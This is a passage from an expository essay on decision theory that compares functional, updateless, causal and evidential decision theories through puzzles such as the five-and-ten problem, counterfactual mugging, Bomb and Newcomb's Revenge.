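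Like UDT, FDT has one version that sets a single output, as in the formula above, and another, preferred by Yudkowsky and Soares, that sets a whole policy. In *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma*, loops (2026) describes 1,000 identical agents who each know their own serial number. An agent can pay $1 to volunteer, and if anyone volunteers, everyone who didn't gets $1,000,000. In loops's view, an agent that sets only its own output would never volunteer, because it would treat agents with other numbers as independent. The best policy is for only the agent with one particular number to volunteer, which is worth almost $999,000 to an agent that doesn't yet know its number. There are 1,000 such policies, and the 2017 paper has no rule for choosing among them.

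The logical notion of causation also makes FDT's graph harder to discover. An experimenter could in principle learn what CDT needs to know by randomly assigning acts to people and recording the results, provided the predictor didn't foresee the assignment. For CDT without updating, the experimenter would assign decision rules instead. EDT only requires observing what happens to people who choose each act. But FDT requires knowing what would happen if a function returned something it doesn't return, and no experiment can make it do that. MacDermott and colleagues call this FDT's epistemic problem. They suggest EDT without updating as an adequate substitute, since it seems to disagree with FDT only about problems that philosophers consider poorly defined, such as the smoking lesion.

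### The five-and-ten problem

If a player's decision function returns one-boxing, it does so as a matter of logic, so it could not return two-boxing on the same input. To evaluate two-boxing, FDT therefore needs a logical counterfactual, a claim about what would follow if something impossible were true. FDT's inventors admit that they don't have a satisfactory account of such counterfactuals, and Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, say that a full statement of the theory will need one. Critics object to some of FDT's advice, such as taking a box that visibly holds a bomb, but Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, concentrates on the need for logical counterfactuals.

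Ordinary logic is not a safe replacement, as the five-and-ten problem illustrates. An agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and it wants as much money as possible. It knows its own source code, and it chooses by searching for proofs of pairs of conditionals of this form:

If I take the $5, I get x. If I take the $10, I get y.

It takes the $5 if it finds a proof of such a pair with x greater than y, and otherwise it takes the $10. This looks sensible, but consider the pair "if I take the $5, I get $5" and "if I take the $10, I get $0". Call the pair S. The agent can reason as follows:

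1. Suppose that my search finds a proof of S. I will then take the $5, because 5 is greater than 0.
2. I will get $5, so the first conditional is true.
3. I will not take the $10. In ordinary logic, a conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false, so the second conditional is true as well.
4. Therefore, if S has a proof, S is true.

By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, if a sufficiently strong system can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true", then it can prove the statement itself. S therefore has a proof. If the agent searches for long enough, it finds the proof and takes the $5. Both conditionals are then true and the agent has made no logical mistake, but the second conditional was a bad reason to reject the $10.

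EDT has a similar difficulty with probabilities. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent who may take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray reverses her choice, and she then needs a $1,000 medical check. If she is almost sure she will take the $1, taking the $100 is a sign that a ray has hit her. Conditional on taking the $100, she expects to lose about $900, so she takes the $1, as she predicted.

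An agent can escape both traps by setting its act from outside and ignoring what it has proved or expects about its own choice. CDT does this, and with the notes it only has to consider what happens after the agent takes one. FDT also intervenes, but it sets the output of a function, so it must also know which other facts would change with that output. An agent could instead suppose that it uses a different decision function, rather than that its own function returns something different. But as Yudkowsky and Soares observe, the predictor examined the original function. The agent would have to imagine the predictor making the prediction that fits the replacement, so it would still need to know which other facts to change.

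### Taylor's objection

Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction. This comparison covers only part of what FDT needs, because mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is true, while a follower of FDT may know exactly what her function returns and must still work out what would happen if it returned something else.

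Jessica Taylor, posting as jessicata (October 2026), argued in *A cat-belling problem for FDT* that formalizing FDT is a philosophical problem as well as a difficult one. The title alludes to the fable in which the mice agree that the cat should wear a bell, but none of them can put it on. She thinks nobody can adequately formalize the theory because the logical counterfactuals it needs do not exist. Her criticism applies to the 2017 formula, and she exempts TDT, UDT and a version of EDT that conditions on logical facts.

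Taylor works with a mathematical theory, such as standard arithmetic, that can prove what a program returns whenever the program returns anything. The counterfactuals start from the assumption that a program behaves differently from how it actually does. If a player's function returns one-boxing, the theory proves that it does, so adding the statement that it returns two-boxing produces a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so one can derive both that the opaque box would be empty and that it would be full.

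A useful answer requires giving up some mathematical truths and keeping others. Suppose that 6,288 + 1,048 were 3,159. Would 6,288 + 1,049 then be 3,160, or would it still be 7,337? Arithmetic doesn't settle this. The same question arises in Newcomb's problem if the predictor reaches the player's answer by a different calculation, because someone must then decide whether that calculation would also have come out differently. FDT recommends one-boxing only if it would.

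Defenders can reply that FDT doesn't need a general theory of impossible suppositions. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an agent only has to judge how predictions of its own act would change, which people already do fairly well. *Contaminated Worlds Theory*, an essay on a personal website, suggests that FDT may be limited enough in scope for a formal system to succeed, but calls this speculative. One could also look only at which computations use the results of which others, instead of asking how mathematics as a whole would change. This works if the predictor runs the player's own program, but it doesn't cover a predictor that gets the same answer by other means.

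*How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026), a parable from November 2026, offers another possible answer, although it mentions neither Taylor nor FDT. A robot delivers pizzas by launching them through space. A customer sues because his pizza took an hour, when a shorter route would have taken 15 minutes. The robot replies that its programming made the shorter route logically impossible, so nobody can say how long it would have taken. The court rules for the customer. He has simulated the pizza's flight with a different launch speed and direction, without simulating the robot that chose them, and robots plan their deliveries the same way.

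This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a deterministic agent can never consider its alternatives. But it supports the counterfactuals of CDT better than those of FDT. The pizza's flight doesn't depend on how the robot reasons, so a simulation can leave the robot out. In Newcomb's problem, the player's reasoning also affects what happens inside the predictor. If a simulation changes only her act, the prediction stays the same and two-boxing gets her more money. If it changes the prediction too, whoever designed it has already assumed that the act and the prediction are linked.

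That decision might belong to the statement of the problem. A correspondent whose comments MIRI published suggests that FDT shows how to formalize problems with good predictors more than it corrects other decision theories, and that standard methods give the right answer once the problem is precise enough. This would answer Taylor in thought experiments, where the author can stipulate that the predictor runs the player's function and draw the arrows accordingly, but an agent in the real world has to work out the arrows itself.

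Another option is to treat the function's output as an uncertain fact and condition on it, as in the version of EDT that Taylor exempts. Yudkowsky and Soares mention such a version of FDT but have no definition of probabilities conditional on false logical statements. An agent that knows what its function returns would again face the problem of conditioning on something with probability zero. With these replies, FDT gives a clear answer when the links are given, but nobody has supplied a general method for finding them.

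### Does a statistical predictor depend on your decision function?

A predictor like Neal's sorts players by features such as height or schooling. Its forecast correlates with a player's choice but does not subjunctively depend on her decision function F, so there is no arrow from F to the forecast. In Neal's example with two categories, a player who doesn't know her category assigns the same 31% chance to the box being full whichever output of F she supposes. FDT therefore recommends taking both boxes, whereas EDT recommends taking one.

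Some statistics do depend on a player's decision function, however. Suppose that a predictor sorts people by the decision theory they follow, without modelling anyone's reasoning, and has found that followers of FDT nearly always take one box. If FDT returned two-boxing in this problem, those earlier players would have taken both boxes, and the predictor would now expect a new follower of FDT to do the same. The prediction therefore depends on the function through the earlier players' choices, so the source of the predictor's data matters, not whether it uses statistics or a simulation.

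With real people the boundary is unclear, because no two players have exactly the same beliefs or reason in the same way. A student's classmates, for example, may share only some of her reasoning. Levinstein and Soares say that FDT needs theories of both algorithmic similarity and logical counterfactuals. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* treats developing a theory of logical counterfactuals as the task of working out which processes subjunctively depend on which others.

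FDT can recommend one-boxing even if the prediction depends only slightly on the player's decision function. Let d be the probability that the box is full if F is one-boxing minus the probability that it is full if F is two-boxing. One-boxing gains d × $1,000,000 on average and costs $1,000, so FDT recommends it when d is more than 0.001. If a player thinks there is a 1% chance that the predictor has modelled her reasoning perfectly, and that otherwise the prediction has nothing to do with her decision function, one-boxing earns her $9,000 more on average than two-boxing. Since Nozick didn't say how the predictor works, a follower of FDT would probably take one box in his problem. But FDT doesn't provide a way to calculate whether a partial resemblance between two people's reasoning makes d 0.01 or 0.0001.

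The statistical predictor also casts doubt on MacDermott and colleagues' proposed substitute, EDT without updating. If a player doesn't know her category, her policy is evidence about it, so EDT without updating recommends taking one box where FDT recommends taking two. Neal's problem is well defined, unlike the smoking lesion. Anyone who accepts FDT's answer to it can't avoid searching for the right counterfactuals by switching to EDT without updating.

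## What can an agent lose by refusing to update?

In counterfactual mugging, an agent that refuses to update pays Omega $100 after the coin lands tails, because on heads it would have received $10,000 for being disposed to pay. That disposition has an expected value of $4,950 before the toss, but once the agent knows the coin landed tails, paying only loses it $100. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov adds that the coin is deterministic, so the agent can't console itself by thinking that the coin also landed heads somewhere.

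CDT and EDT agents both keep the $100, according to LessWrong's old wiki entry on *Counterfactual Mugging*. A CDT agent may pay if Omega will come back with new coins, because paying now may make Omega more likely to expect payment next time. The hard case is a single game, in which the payment will never bring the agent anything.

A policy of paying is worth h × $10,000 − (1 − h) × $100, where h is the prior probability of heads, so UDT pays whenever h is above about 0.0099. A UDT agent with a prior of 2% for heads would pay, although it expects a 98% chance of losing $100.

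### Who gets the benefit?

Refusing to update sometimes benefits the agent that does it. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem has a slow computer and the player has a fast one. She can run the predictor's program to find out what it predicted. If she updates on the result, she takes both boxes, whatever the prediction was. The predictor can't simulate her, but it can work out from her decision rule that she will do this, so it leaves the opaque box empty and she gets $1,000. If she instead settles on one-boxing without using the result, she gets $1,000,000.

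Demski (2018), in *Two Types of Updatelessness*, calls cases of this kind "all-upside", because the agent who makes the choice also collects the gain. He calls counterfactual mugging "mixed-upside". There the gain goes to a possible self that the agent no longer believes in, and the size of the gain depends entirely on the prior.

A commenter objected that the gain goes to a different possible self in both cases. On this view, the cases differ because you exist in counterfactual mugging whatever you do, whereas the player with the fast computer can make her own situation impossible by choosing differently. Demski accepted this and restated his distinction as one between all-upside cases, where the updateless policy is a definite improvement, and mixed-upside cases, where it is a gamble.

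By that test, transparent Newcomb can be either. With a perfect predictor, an agent whose policy is to one-box on seeing a full box always gets $1,000,000, and an agent whose policy is to two-box always gets $1,000. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the two-boxing agent does better when the predictor errs, so choosing between the policies is a bet at odds of 99 to 1.

A small change turns counterfactual mugging into an all-upside case as well. Let Omega ask for $100 however the coin lands, and then give you $10,000 if you would have paid on the other result. Someone who always pays ends up $9,900 ahead. Someone who updates, and thinks her answer on heads has nothing to do with her answer on tails, refuses either way and gets nothing. (A follower of EDT might pay anyway, since her answer on heads is good evidence of what she would have said on tails.)

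Demski thinks that agents may need separate methods for the two kinds of case. An all-upside case requires no trade-off, so a theory could offer firm guarantees about it, and some theories recommend the updateless act only there. Such a theory would suit anyone who wants the million but finds it absurd to pay Omega, though not those who want an agent to endorse its own decision rule. Another commenter pointed out that, under ordinary expected utility theory, an agent should accept an offer today to become someone who will pay in tomorrow's mugging. An agent that can rewrite itself would therefore not keep a rule against paying.

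### Ruin for the sake of a dollar

Critics have constructed cases in which the agent loses much more than $100. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Schwarz calls some of FDT's advice insane. Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and you are certain you will never be in this position again. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. FDT can tell you to refuse, because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail is no longer an option.

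A defender answered that FDT's advice depends on how often the blackmailer makes mistakes. Suppose ruin would cost you $100,000, and the blackmailer threatens everyone who would pay and threatens people who would refuse with probability e. A policy of paying costs $1, and a policy of refusing costs e × $100,000 on average. An FDT agent therefore refuses only if e is below one in 100,000. If the blackmailer threatens even 1% of refusers, refusing costs $1,000 on average, so an FDT agent pays.

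This makes the advice less reckless than it sounds, but Schwarz needs only one counterexample, and a more accurate blackmailer provides one. If e is one in a million, refusing costs ten cents on average, while paying costs $1. FDT therefore refuses, and one refuser in a million loses $100,000 to save $1. Schwarz concedes that he can't prove from neutral premises that this person has chosen badly.

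A milder example came out of the discussion under his post. On Monday Alice pays Fred $20 for walking her dog, and on Friday she asks him for $9 back. She convinces him that on Monday she had worked out that he would return the $9 if he followed FDT, which amused her so much that she paid him $20 instead of $10. Under FDT, Fred compares the $11 he ends up with if he returns the $9 with the $10 she would otherwise have paid him, so he returns it. But he already has the $20, and would keep all of it if he refused.

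In Schwarz's strangest case, Procreation, an agent doesn't update even on his own existence. A man is sure that having children would make him miserable, though he would rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose he values a good life at 10, a miserable one at 2 and not existing at 0, and is 90% confident that his father did whatever FDT recommends. If FDT recommended having no children, he would have a 10% chance of a good life, for an expected value of 1. If it recommended having them, he would have a 90% chance of a miserable life, for an expected value of 1.8. FDT therefore recommends having children, although he knows that he exists either way.

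Some defenders reply that the story is inconsistent because the father would have needed the same reason to have children, which requires a grandfather who faced the same choice, and so on without end. But Schwarz's man only has evidence that his father was in his position. That evidence is enough for the calculation, even if he is wrong about his father.

### A bomb in plain sight

The best-known case is Bomb, from the philosopher William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). You must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Left is free, but you can see a live bomb in it that will burn you slowly to death if you take that box. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you and put the bomb in Left if it predicted that you would take Right. Otherwise, it put nothing there. It wrote you a note saying that it predicted Right. It makes a mistake once in a trillion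 trillion cases. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your actions again.

CDT and EDT recommend taking Right. FDT recommends taking Left, because if your decision function returned Left on seeing the bomb, the simulation would almost certainly have returned Left too, and the Left box would have been empty. A policy of taking Left avoids the $100 that taking Right always costs and does harm only if the predictor errs, so it is better as long as burning to death is less bad than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

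MacAskill thinks any plausible decision theory should respect a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain of the state of the world and the result of each act should choose the act with the best result. An agent who sees the bomb doesn't need to calculate expected utility, because she knows what will happen if she takes either box. He considers FDT's advice in this case worse than any advice CDT or EDT gives.

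Demski replied to MacAskill that FDT should be judged by the prior that defines the problem. By that standard, a person who takes Left and burns is like a gambler who took a bet at a trillion trillion to one in her favour and lost. It would be odd for her to call the bet irrational just because she lost. The comparison is imperfect, because the gambler can't take back her stake, whereas the person in front of the boxes can still pay $100 and live. Gamblers would all cancel their losing bets if a casino let them do so for a small fee, but Demski could answer that a casino which foresaw this would never have offered them such good odds.

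He also holds that a decision problem should explain how agents get into it. As described, Bomb almost never happens to people who would take Left, so it has almost no weight in FDT's evaluation of policies. MacAskill starts from the moment at which the agent sees the bomb, and treats how she got there as background. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends FDT by stressing that the agent and the predictor depend on the same decision procedure. But a critic can accept that dependence and still deny that it gives the agent a reason to take Left and burn.

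MacAskill doubts the dependence too. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two calculators run different algorithms if the sign means the same thing in both places, but the same algorithm if its meaning is reversed there. He thinks nothing in the machines themselves determines which description is right, so nothing determines whether the dead predictor ran your algorithm, and FDT has no definite advice about Bomb. Demski grants that the difficulty is serious, but thinks an agent could treat the question as subjective, as Bayesians already treat their priors.

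Dai noticed that Bomb doesn't specify what the simulated person sees. If she sees an empty Left box, she will take it, and the predictor will predict Left whatever you would do on seeing a bomb. Your response to the bomb then has no influence on the prediction, and UDT agrees that you should take Right. If the simulated person also sees a bomb, you can't tell whether you are real or simulated. Someone who cares only about herself would reason that no choice can hurt her if she is simulated, but taking Left could kill her if she is real, so she would take Right. UDT can't recommend this, because it doesn't allow preferences that depend on which copy she is. Another reader objected that even someone this selfish would have bound herself in advance to take Left. Dai agreed, but saw no answer to a person who says that she did not bind herself and now prefers to live.

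### Whose prior, and from when?

MacAskill also attacks the standard of judging choices by the prior. Suppose your prior was that you prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but you have since tasted both and found that you prefer hummus. By that standard, he says, you should still choose avocado, which is absurd.

Demski points out that this objection fails because a policy can respond to what you learn. Suppose the prior gives probability 0.7 to your preferring avocado to hummus, and the sandwich you prefer is worth 1 and the other 0. Always choosing avocado has an expected value of 0.7, while choosing whichever you turn out to prefer has a value of 1. So even under the prior, the best policy is to choose hummus if you learn that you prefer it. Refusing to update changes an agent's choice only if its response to one observation can affect what it observes, or what it would get after observing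 something else, and neither is true of the sandwiches.

A bad prior can still do lasting damage. An agent whose prior allowed for biased coins can adopt the policy of refusing to pay Omega whenever it learns that the coin was heavily weighted towards tails. But the agent uses its prior to compare policies, and no policy can correct that prior. Suppose it began with a probability of 0.5 for heads when a sensible judge would have said 0.001. The agent will pay Omega, and by the judge's probability this policy loses about $90 on average.

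*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) describes how such losses could accumulate. You pay Omega $100 after a coin lands tails. The next week, Omega asks again and explains that it is using the same toss. Your prior still gives heads a probability of 0.5, so the calculation is unchanged and you pay again. After a year of weekly visits, you have paid $5,200 over one toss that you knew all along had landed tails. Under your prior, this is still a good policy, with an expected value of $257,400 if Omega would have paid out every week on heads.

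It is also unclear when the agent should fix its prior. The argument that an agent would rewrite itself to pay in tomorrow's mugging supports using today's beliefs. It gives no reason to pay for a toss that the agent already knows about when it rewrites itself. An agent that became updateless at its creation would pay in both cases. Fixing the prior earlier commits the agent to more bets, based on beliefs it formed when it knew less.

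Demski argues that an agent should not replace its own prior with Omega's, even though Omega designed the game. The agent shouldn't hand over $10 in the real world for the sake of $1 million in a world it always thought incredibly unlikely, just because Omega considered that world likely. But how Omega chooses its bets still matters. If Omega looks for statements that are false but too complicated for the agent to check, and asks the agent to pay because they are false, the agent should refuse even if its own prior gave them a fair chance of being true.

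A prior may also contain bizarre hypotheses that an ordinary Bayesian would soon discard. Readers of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* discuss one in which powerful lizards reward and punish agents for how they behave across many worlds. An updating agent can disregard the lizards after observing none, but an updateless agent keeps weighing their rewards at the original odds. One commenter suggests that capping the utility of any outcome would reduce the lizards' influence on decisions made on Earth, but then describes a reward scheme that might get around the cap.

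### Being updateless with an open mind

An agent may also fail to think of a possibility, in which case its prior gives that possibility no weight and no policy covers it. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) proposes that when an agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it should revise its prior to include it and then reassess its plan using the revised prior. The agent still doesn't update on ordinary evidence.

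Suppose an agent resolves never to give in to blackmail because it assumes that blackmailers only threaten people who they think will pay. It later realises that some blackmailers threaten everybody and always carry out their threats. An ordinary updateless agent would keep refusing, but an open-minded one asks what it would have resolved if it had thought of such blackmailers from the start, and it may start paying.

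A reader complained that any way of revoking a commitment gives up some of its value. *Open-minded updatelessness* replies that the agent gives up nothing by the standard that counts, because it does what would have been best by the prior it should have had. That is a fair answer for an agent that was simply ignorant, but it is less reassuring if opponents can choose what to bring to the agent's attention, since they then have a reason to supply ideas that would make it revoke its commitment. The proposal also needs to distinguish learning that something is true from learning that it is possible. In the example of Omega's weekly visits, the agent already knew that tails was possible and gave it the right probability, so it would go on paying if it revised its prior only for new possibilities.

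### Coins made of mathematics

Omega can use a mathematical fact instead of a coin. Suppose it picks a number of about 100 digits in a way that seems random. It would have given you $10,000 if the number had been prime, provided that you would pay $100 if it were not. Omega tells you that the number is not prime and asks for the $100.

There is no chance in this game, and anyone with a computer could check the number. Your prior probability that it is prime must therefore reflect what you hadn't yet worked out, and the advice depends on how much that was:

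| What you have worked out | Probability that the number is prime | Average value of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Only its size | 0.0043 | −$56 |
| It is odd | 0.0087 | −$12 |
| It is odd and not divisible by 3 | 0.0130 | +$32 |
| The complete answer | 0 | −$100 |

Whether an updateless agent should pay depends on when it stops calculating. It should pay if it stops after two easy checks, but not if it stops earlier or finishes the calculation. In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski asks how many facts about prime numbers the agent may use. If it ignores too little mathematics, it knows the answer and refuses to pay, but if it ignores too much, it no longer understands the game and might do anything. He finds no clear line between too little and too much.

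A commenter there tried to make the problem exact with an agent that reasons by proofs. The agent can search only short proofs. The predictor can search medium-length ones, which are enough to simulate the agent, but determining how the mathematical coin landed takes a long proof. The agent easily proves that paying brings −$100 in one case and $10,000 in the other, a total of $9,900. Refusing could beat this only if the predictor had a medium-length proof that the agent would pay when asked. But if the agent refuses, the predictor can also prove that it refuses. Together, the two proofs would give a medium-length proof of how the coin landed, which by assumption doesn't exist, so the agent pays.

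The commenter was not satisfied with this result. The agent doesn't know that the coin is hard. As far as it can prove, a medium proof might settle the coin in a way that makes the predictor reward everybody, including those who refuse. So the agent pays without being able to tell what would happen if it refused.

Demski suggested that an agent could guess from experience that a particular problem is hard. Logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them with further computation, might supply such guesses. The agent could then think for a short, fixed time, choose a program to succeed it, and hand over control. A good successor would calculate how the coin landed if someone offered a bet on it, but would pay without using the answer if Omega asked for money. However, nobody in the discussion had a rule for how long the agent should think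 before choosing. After very little thought, its mathematical beliefs may be so poor that it picks a terrible successor, but after too much, it already knows how the coin landed.

### Dai's second thoughts

By 2023 Dai himself was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track. It had looked like a clear advance at first, because it dealt with Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging, cooperation between copies and puzzles about one's own location all at once. He had come to think its main achievement might be to show that decision theory is more puzzling than anyone had realised.

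Several of his doubts concern the refusal to update. He listed the trouble with mathematical facts as an open problem, along with the danger that agents will race to commit themselves before thinking about what others will do. Another problem is selfishness. Suppose a woman who cares only about herself is about to be copied. Beforehand, she wants either copy to give up $1 if the other would gain $100, since she could be either one. Afterwards, the copy who has to pay has no selfish reason to do it. UDT avoids this conflict by excluding such selfish preferences, but people seem to have them.

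One respondent, less pessimistic than Dai, argued that later mathematical work on learning agents supports most of what UDT recommends, even if none of the early attempts to formalise it was right. Dai answered that approaches that look close to solving a philosophical problem often run into new problems.

### Caring about worlds that did not happen

Dai also listed a worry about where an agent's preferences come from. Under UDT, a dispute over how likely you are to be one observer rather than another becomes a dispute over how much you care about each. One can treat updating the same way. When a Bayesian learns that the coin landed tails, she gives the heads world a probability of zero. She would make the same choices if she kept its probability at 0.5 and stopped caring what happens in it.

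On this reading, someone who pays Omega and someone who refuses care about different things, and neither has made a mistake about probability. Caring can also come in degrees. Let g be the weight you give a dollar in the excluded world, compared with a dollar in this one. With a fair coin, you should pay if g × $10,000 is more than $100, so a weight just above 0.01 is enough. If Omega had offered $101 on heads instead of $10,000, g would have to exceed about 0.99. Most people who feel some pull towards paying in the original game would probably refuse in this one, and a moderate g explains both reactions. Alternatively, a person might let what she has learned change her concern for herself but not her concern for others.

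Under this reinterpretation, refusing to pay looks less like an error, but your earlier plan still conflicts with your later choice. Before the toss, you care about both worlds equally and would bind yourself to pay, but afterward you care about one of them less. Your earlier self can foresee this change and would pay to prevent it.

### Keeping faith with an earlier self

One can also keep CDT or EDT as the theory of rational choice and treat updatelessness as a kind of loyalty. Everyone agrees that it is often worth binding yourself in advance. Since you can't foresee every game, you might resolve to do whatever you would have wanted to bind yourself to do. When Omega asks for $100, you pay to keep that resolution, not because paying is the best choice now. This gives much the same advice as an updateless theory, without claiming that your choice affects the past or worlds that don't exist.

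MacAskill proposes a similar alternative, which would apply CDT to everything one can evaluate, including acts, characters and rules. The right act in a prisoner's dilemma may then be to defect, even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. Likewise, a person who takes Left in Bomb has chosen wrongly, even if she has the best possible character and the act flows from it. The appeal to loyalty is meant to give her a reason for the act itself.

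A promise is a familiar reason to act when a person has actually made one. In Nesov's game, you hear of the offer only after the coin has landed, so you are keeping a promise that you would have made if someone had asked. Even if you resolved years ago to pay in games like this one, you still need a reason to keep that resolution once it can bring you nothing.

Schwarz suggests where such a reason might come from. An agent can resist blackmail without FDT if she is proud enough to prefer ruin to submission, because CDT takes all her desires into account, including her pride. Loyalty to an earlier self could work the same way. If that loyalty is worth more than $100 to you, paying Omega is also rational under CDT. To take Left in Bomb on these grounds, you would have to value that loyalty more than your life.

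## Do one-boxers' larger winnings show that they are rational?

The Bomb case counts against FDT if we judge a decision theory by its advice to someone who can already see her situation. FDT's defenders usually judge a theory instead by how well its followers do on average. One-boxers have used that test against CDT since the 1970s, usually by asking, as a taunt, why two-boxers aren't rich if they're so smart.

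### The argument from riches

Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, sets out a version that Arif Ahmed and Huw Price published in 2012. Slightly reworded, it has four steps:

1. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers win more on average than two-boxers.
2. Everyone can see that this is true.
3. One-boxing therefore foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
4. CDT therefore commits its followers to the option that foreseeably does worse.

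Ahmed and Price conclude that taking one box is rational. A two-boxer can accept all four steps if "does better" means only that one-boxers end up with more money, but she denies that the conclusion follows.

In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis replies that two-boxers never had a choice about the million. When they chose, there was no million to be had, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He prefers to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, since the irrational choice does not cause the reward.

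Lewis hoped both sides could agree that a good predictor can enrich irrational people, whatever rationality turns out to be. He found that one-boxers can consistently deny this. Suppose the predictor announces that it will leave $1 million only for people it expects to make the choice that EDT rejects. If EDT rejects one-boxing, a one-boxer can expect the million and a two-boxer can't, so EDT recommends one-boxing. If EDT rejects two-boxing, a two-boxer can expect $1,001,000, so EDT recommends two-boxing. If EDT rejects neither, the predictor never leaves the million, and EDT must reject one-boxing because it forgoes $1,000. Every case leads to a contradiction, so no predictor can do what it announced.

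Followers of EDT can therefore maintain that rational people never foreseeably lose out in this way, while followers of CDT can maintain that they sometimes do. Lewis calls this a standoff. Adam Bales also argues, in *Richness and rationality* (2018), that one-boxers' larger winnings don't settle the debate over CDT.

### A game in which EDT earns less

Lewis's proof concerns a single choice. Weatherson describes a game with several stages in which followers of EDT foreseeably earn less than followers of one version of CDT. The player sees how a fair coin has landed and announces "Up" or "Down". A demon that hasn't seen the coin, but has already predicted the player's policy almost perfectly, then tries to guess how the coin landed. The table shows the player's payoffs.

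| Coin | Announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

On heads, every theory recommends Up. On tails, a follower of EDT treats her announcement as evidence of what the demon predicted. If she announces Up, the demon probably expected Up on both results, so it has learned nothing and guesses at random, which gives her 34 on average. If she announces Down, the demon probably expected that and correctly guesses tails, which gives her 44. She therefore announces Down, and her announcement always reveals how the coin landed. She gets 40 on heads and 44 on tails, for an average of 42.

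Dmitri Gallow's version of CDT in effect gives the demon's two possible predictions equal weight. Up is then worth 37 on tails and Down is worth 33, so the player announces Up whatever the coin shows. The demon has to guess at random, and the player averages 127. By the standard that Ahmed and Price apply to Newcomb's problem, this game counts against EDT.

The result depends on the payoff of 400. If it were 50, Gallow's theory would average only 39.5 and EDT would average more. Yet the two theories disagree only when the coin lands tails, and neither then considers what the player would have received on heads. Weatherson infers that the argument from riches tests which theory it would have been best to adopt at the start. Followers of EDT can't consistently use that test, because their theory ignores possibilities that the evidence has ruled out. He exempts theories such as FDT from this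 criticism. UDT would choose the policy with the highest average, which is to always announce Up if the payoff is 400 and to reveal the coin if it is 50.

Ian Wells described a two-stage game in which followers of EDT pay to restrict their own later choices and end up poorer than followers of CDT. Ahmed thought the comparison unfair because the players start with different beliefs about what they will do later. Weatherson answers that the same is true in Newcomb's problem, where the one-boxer expects a full box and the two-boxer an empty one. If that difference makes a comparison unfair, it also undermines the original argument against CDT, which compares one-boxers' winnings with two-boxers'.

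### What makes a problem fair?

People who follow a bad decision theory can still win more money if a problem is designed to reward them. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a predictor that rewards people who always choose the act whose name comes first in the alphabet and punishes everyone else. These winnings give nobody a reason to adopt the alphabetical rule, and a two-boxer can argue that one-boxers' winnings likewise give nobody a reason to one-box.

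Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the alphabet predictor responds to how people decide, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds only to what it expects them to do. Anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million, whatever her reasons. They call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. They claim that FDT seems to do better than CDT and EDT across such problems, and they haven't been able to construct an intuitively fair one in which FDT loses to a rival.

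In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) has a similar requirement. He would exclude any problem whose rewards essentially depend on the player's decision theory, just as a medical researcher would disregard a trial in which someone had poisoned all the patients who took the drug. He also thinks the predictor rewards predicted one-boxing, which two-boxers happen to consider irrational. In his view, they should stop saying that it rewards irrationality and accept that rational people can end up poorer.

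The definition of fairness still needs work. Suppose someone copies an FDT follower and punishes any player who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on the player's act, but an FDT follower always suffers it, while followers of other theories may escape. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this game unfair to the FDT follower. They would compare her results with those of a CDT follower who faces a copy of himself, but they have no general method for matching games in this way.

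Fairness in this sense also doesn't settle whether one-boxing is rational. The opening post of *Why one-box?*, a LessWrong discussion, draws a distinction like Joyce's between winning agents and winning decisions. The one-boxer may be the winning agent while two-boxing is still the winning decision, if a decision gets credit only for what it causes. One commenter supposes that the prediction determines whether your daughter lives. That makes two-boxing much harder to accept, but the two-boxer can still give the same reply.

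### Newcomb's Revenge

Schwarz reverses the argument with a problem he calls Newcomb's Revenge. The player again chooses between taking only an opaque box and also taking a transparent box that contains $1,000. This time, a demon has worked out what she would do in the original Newcomb's problem. It put $1 million in the opaque box if she would take both boxes there, and otherwise left it empty.

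Everyone should take both boxes in the Revenge, including followers of FDT, because what the demon puts in the boxes doesn't depend on what they do in the Revenge. People who would two-box in the original problem leave with $1,001,000, and people who would one-box in the original problem leave with $1,000. If one-boxers' larger winnings in the original problem show that they are rational, it is hard to see why two-boxers' larger winnings in the Revenge don't show the opposite.

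Yudkowsky and Soares mention a similar case, in which a mind reader pays a million to people who would two-box in Newcomb's problem. They consider it unfair because the payment depends on behaviour in a different problem. Schwarz sees no relevant difference, since in both problems the demon pays people for having a certain disposition.

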